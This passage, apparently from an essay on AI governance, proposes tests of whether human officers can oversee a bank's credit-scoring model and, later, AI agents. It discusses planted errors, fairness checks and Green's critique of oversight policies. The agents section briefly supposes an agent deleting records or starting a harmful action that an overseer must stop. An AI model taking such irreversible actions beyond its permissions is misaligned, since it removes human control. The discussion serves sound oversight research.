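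Even with 200 files, chance affects the result. An officer who catches only 60 per cent of errors in the long run would still reach 35 out of 50 about one time in ten. A good officer, who catches 80 per cent and wrongly overrules 2 per cent, would miss one of the two pass marks about one time in nine. If an officer fails, the bank should therefore train her and let her try again before taking her off the job.

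For the comparison with unaided work, suppose she judges 40 of the 50 files correctly without the model. She may then accept the model's wrong answer on six of those 40. At the rate of the clinicians in the knee experiment, she would do so on nine or ten. Six out of 40 is a rough measurement, compatible with a long-run rate from 7 to 29 per cent. She should see half the files with the model first and the other half without it first, so that remembering a file doesn't always favour the same condition.

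She cannot fail because of her prediction score. If half of the changes flip the output, someone guessing would get at least 28 out of 40 right less than 1% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence that she can use the explanation. But an officer like Jonas might score lower and still catch most of the errors, and it would be foolish to remove him for the low score.

Finding the files is the hardest part. The bank can easily invent the data faults. For misjudgements, it could use the files of people who borrowed before it bought the model and repaid their loans, but whom the model would have refused. One repaid loan doesn't prove that a refusal would have been wrong, since a risky applicant may have been lucky. So two senior officers could review each file independently, and the bank could drop those on which they disagree.

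Errors are also far more frequent in the test than on the job, appearing in one file in four instead of one in twenty, which will probably keep the officer more alert. At the usual error rate, the bank would need 1,000 files to include 50 errors. At ninety files a day, that would take about eleven days instead of just over two. A shorter test in the officer's normal queue, repeated through the year, might be the best compromise.

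### Cost, context and fairness

The battery would take about five working days per officer, mostly because she has to judge 200 files twice. For a bank with fifty officers, that comes to 250 days, not counting the time needed to prepare the files and analyse the answers. The bank could test ten officers chosen at random to find out whether its oversight works in general, though it would learn nothing certain about the other forty. The provider could do some of this work by testing the screen with a larger group once for each version of the model.

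While the Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for the conformity assessment for high-risk systems to include randomised trials of human oversight. It also proposed that a system should not go into use in its current form if overseers can't prevent its biases. The final Act contains no such requirement. Still, five days of testing per overseer doesn't seem excessive when a wrong decision can make someone lose a home or a job.

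Context is a more serious problem than cost because, as Langer and colleagues note, the skills an overseer needs vary from one use to another. Someone supervising an autonomous vehicle has to stay vigilant for hours, while someone overseeing credit scores may need training in ethical reasoning. A standard could sensibly set the test method and leave each deployer to produce its own results. It would also have to specify when to repeat the test, for example after each new version of the model.

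Even when people disagree about fairness, some cases are easier to test than others. The bank could create pairs of files that are identical except for the applicant's sex, and include in the test some pairs that the model treats differently. The different treatment shows that something is wrong, even if nobody knows which applicants deserve a loan. But an officer who reads one file at a time can't notice the difference, so the test only makes sense for someone who sees both files or a summary of many decisions.

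Disputes about group outcomes, such as how far women's approval rate may fall below men's, are harder. The bank can choose a standard in advance and test whether overseers apply it, but that standard may not be the right one. Langer and colleagues ask whether a monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one kind of unfairness, and the same question applies to a human overseer.

### Overseeing agents

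All of these tests assume that the system produces one output at a time, which someone can accept or reject. But an AI agent plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. An agent that handles loans might request documents, contact an employer, correct an entry in a database and send a decision. A tester can't list all the actions it might take, and some of them can't be undone.

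*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who use agents to write software. The developers restricted what the agent could do before it started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the results. Much of their oversight happened before there was any output to check. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so oversight may differ in other workplaces.

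The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They found code written by agents hard to review, and some treated passing software tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite other research on code that passes its tests but doesn't work. A planted-error test for such overseers should include code like this to identify those who treat passing tests as a guarantee.

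A useful test for an agent's overseer is whether she can tell from its plan and permissions if it could do something irreversible. This is more useful than asking her to predict its every step, which would be hopeless and rather pointless. The lending agent's overseer, for example, might have to notice that it has permission to delete applicants' records, and remove that permission before it starts. The tester could also run stop drills, in which the agent begins to do something harmful, and measure how quickly she stops it and how many actions it completes first. These drills matter more for agents than for credit scores, because a refused credit application can usually wait for review.

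### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) raises a more fundamental objection. After examining 41 policy documents, Green argued that such policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. If people can't, he argued, the policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues) and escape accountability for the damage. An agency can buy a poor system, assign an official to oversee it and blame the official when it fails.

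Experiments on automation bias and explanations give this argument considerable support, but they don't show that oversight always fails. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, for example, did not follow many of the faulty scores. Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective.

Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy relies on them to do it. A test battery could provide that evidence, but only if failure has consequences. If most of the bank's officers miss most of the planted errors after training, the bank should change the model, restrict it to easier cases or stop using it. If the bank instead keeps retesting officers until enough pass, the battery becomes part of the problem Green describes.

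An easy test would be worse than none, because a provider could advertise that 90 per cent of officers predicted its model correctly, and a regulator or judge might take this as proof that they could have caught its errors. When a wrongful refusal came to light, the officer would be blamed because she had a certificate. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An officer who had no way of recognising the error lacked epistemic access, so the responsibility lies with the people who built the system and those who chose to rely on her.
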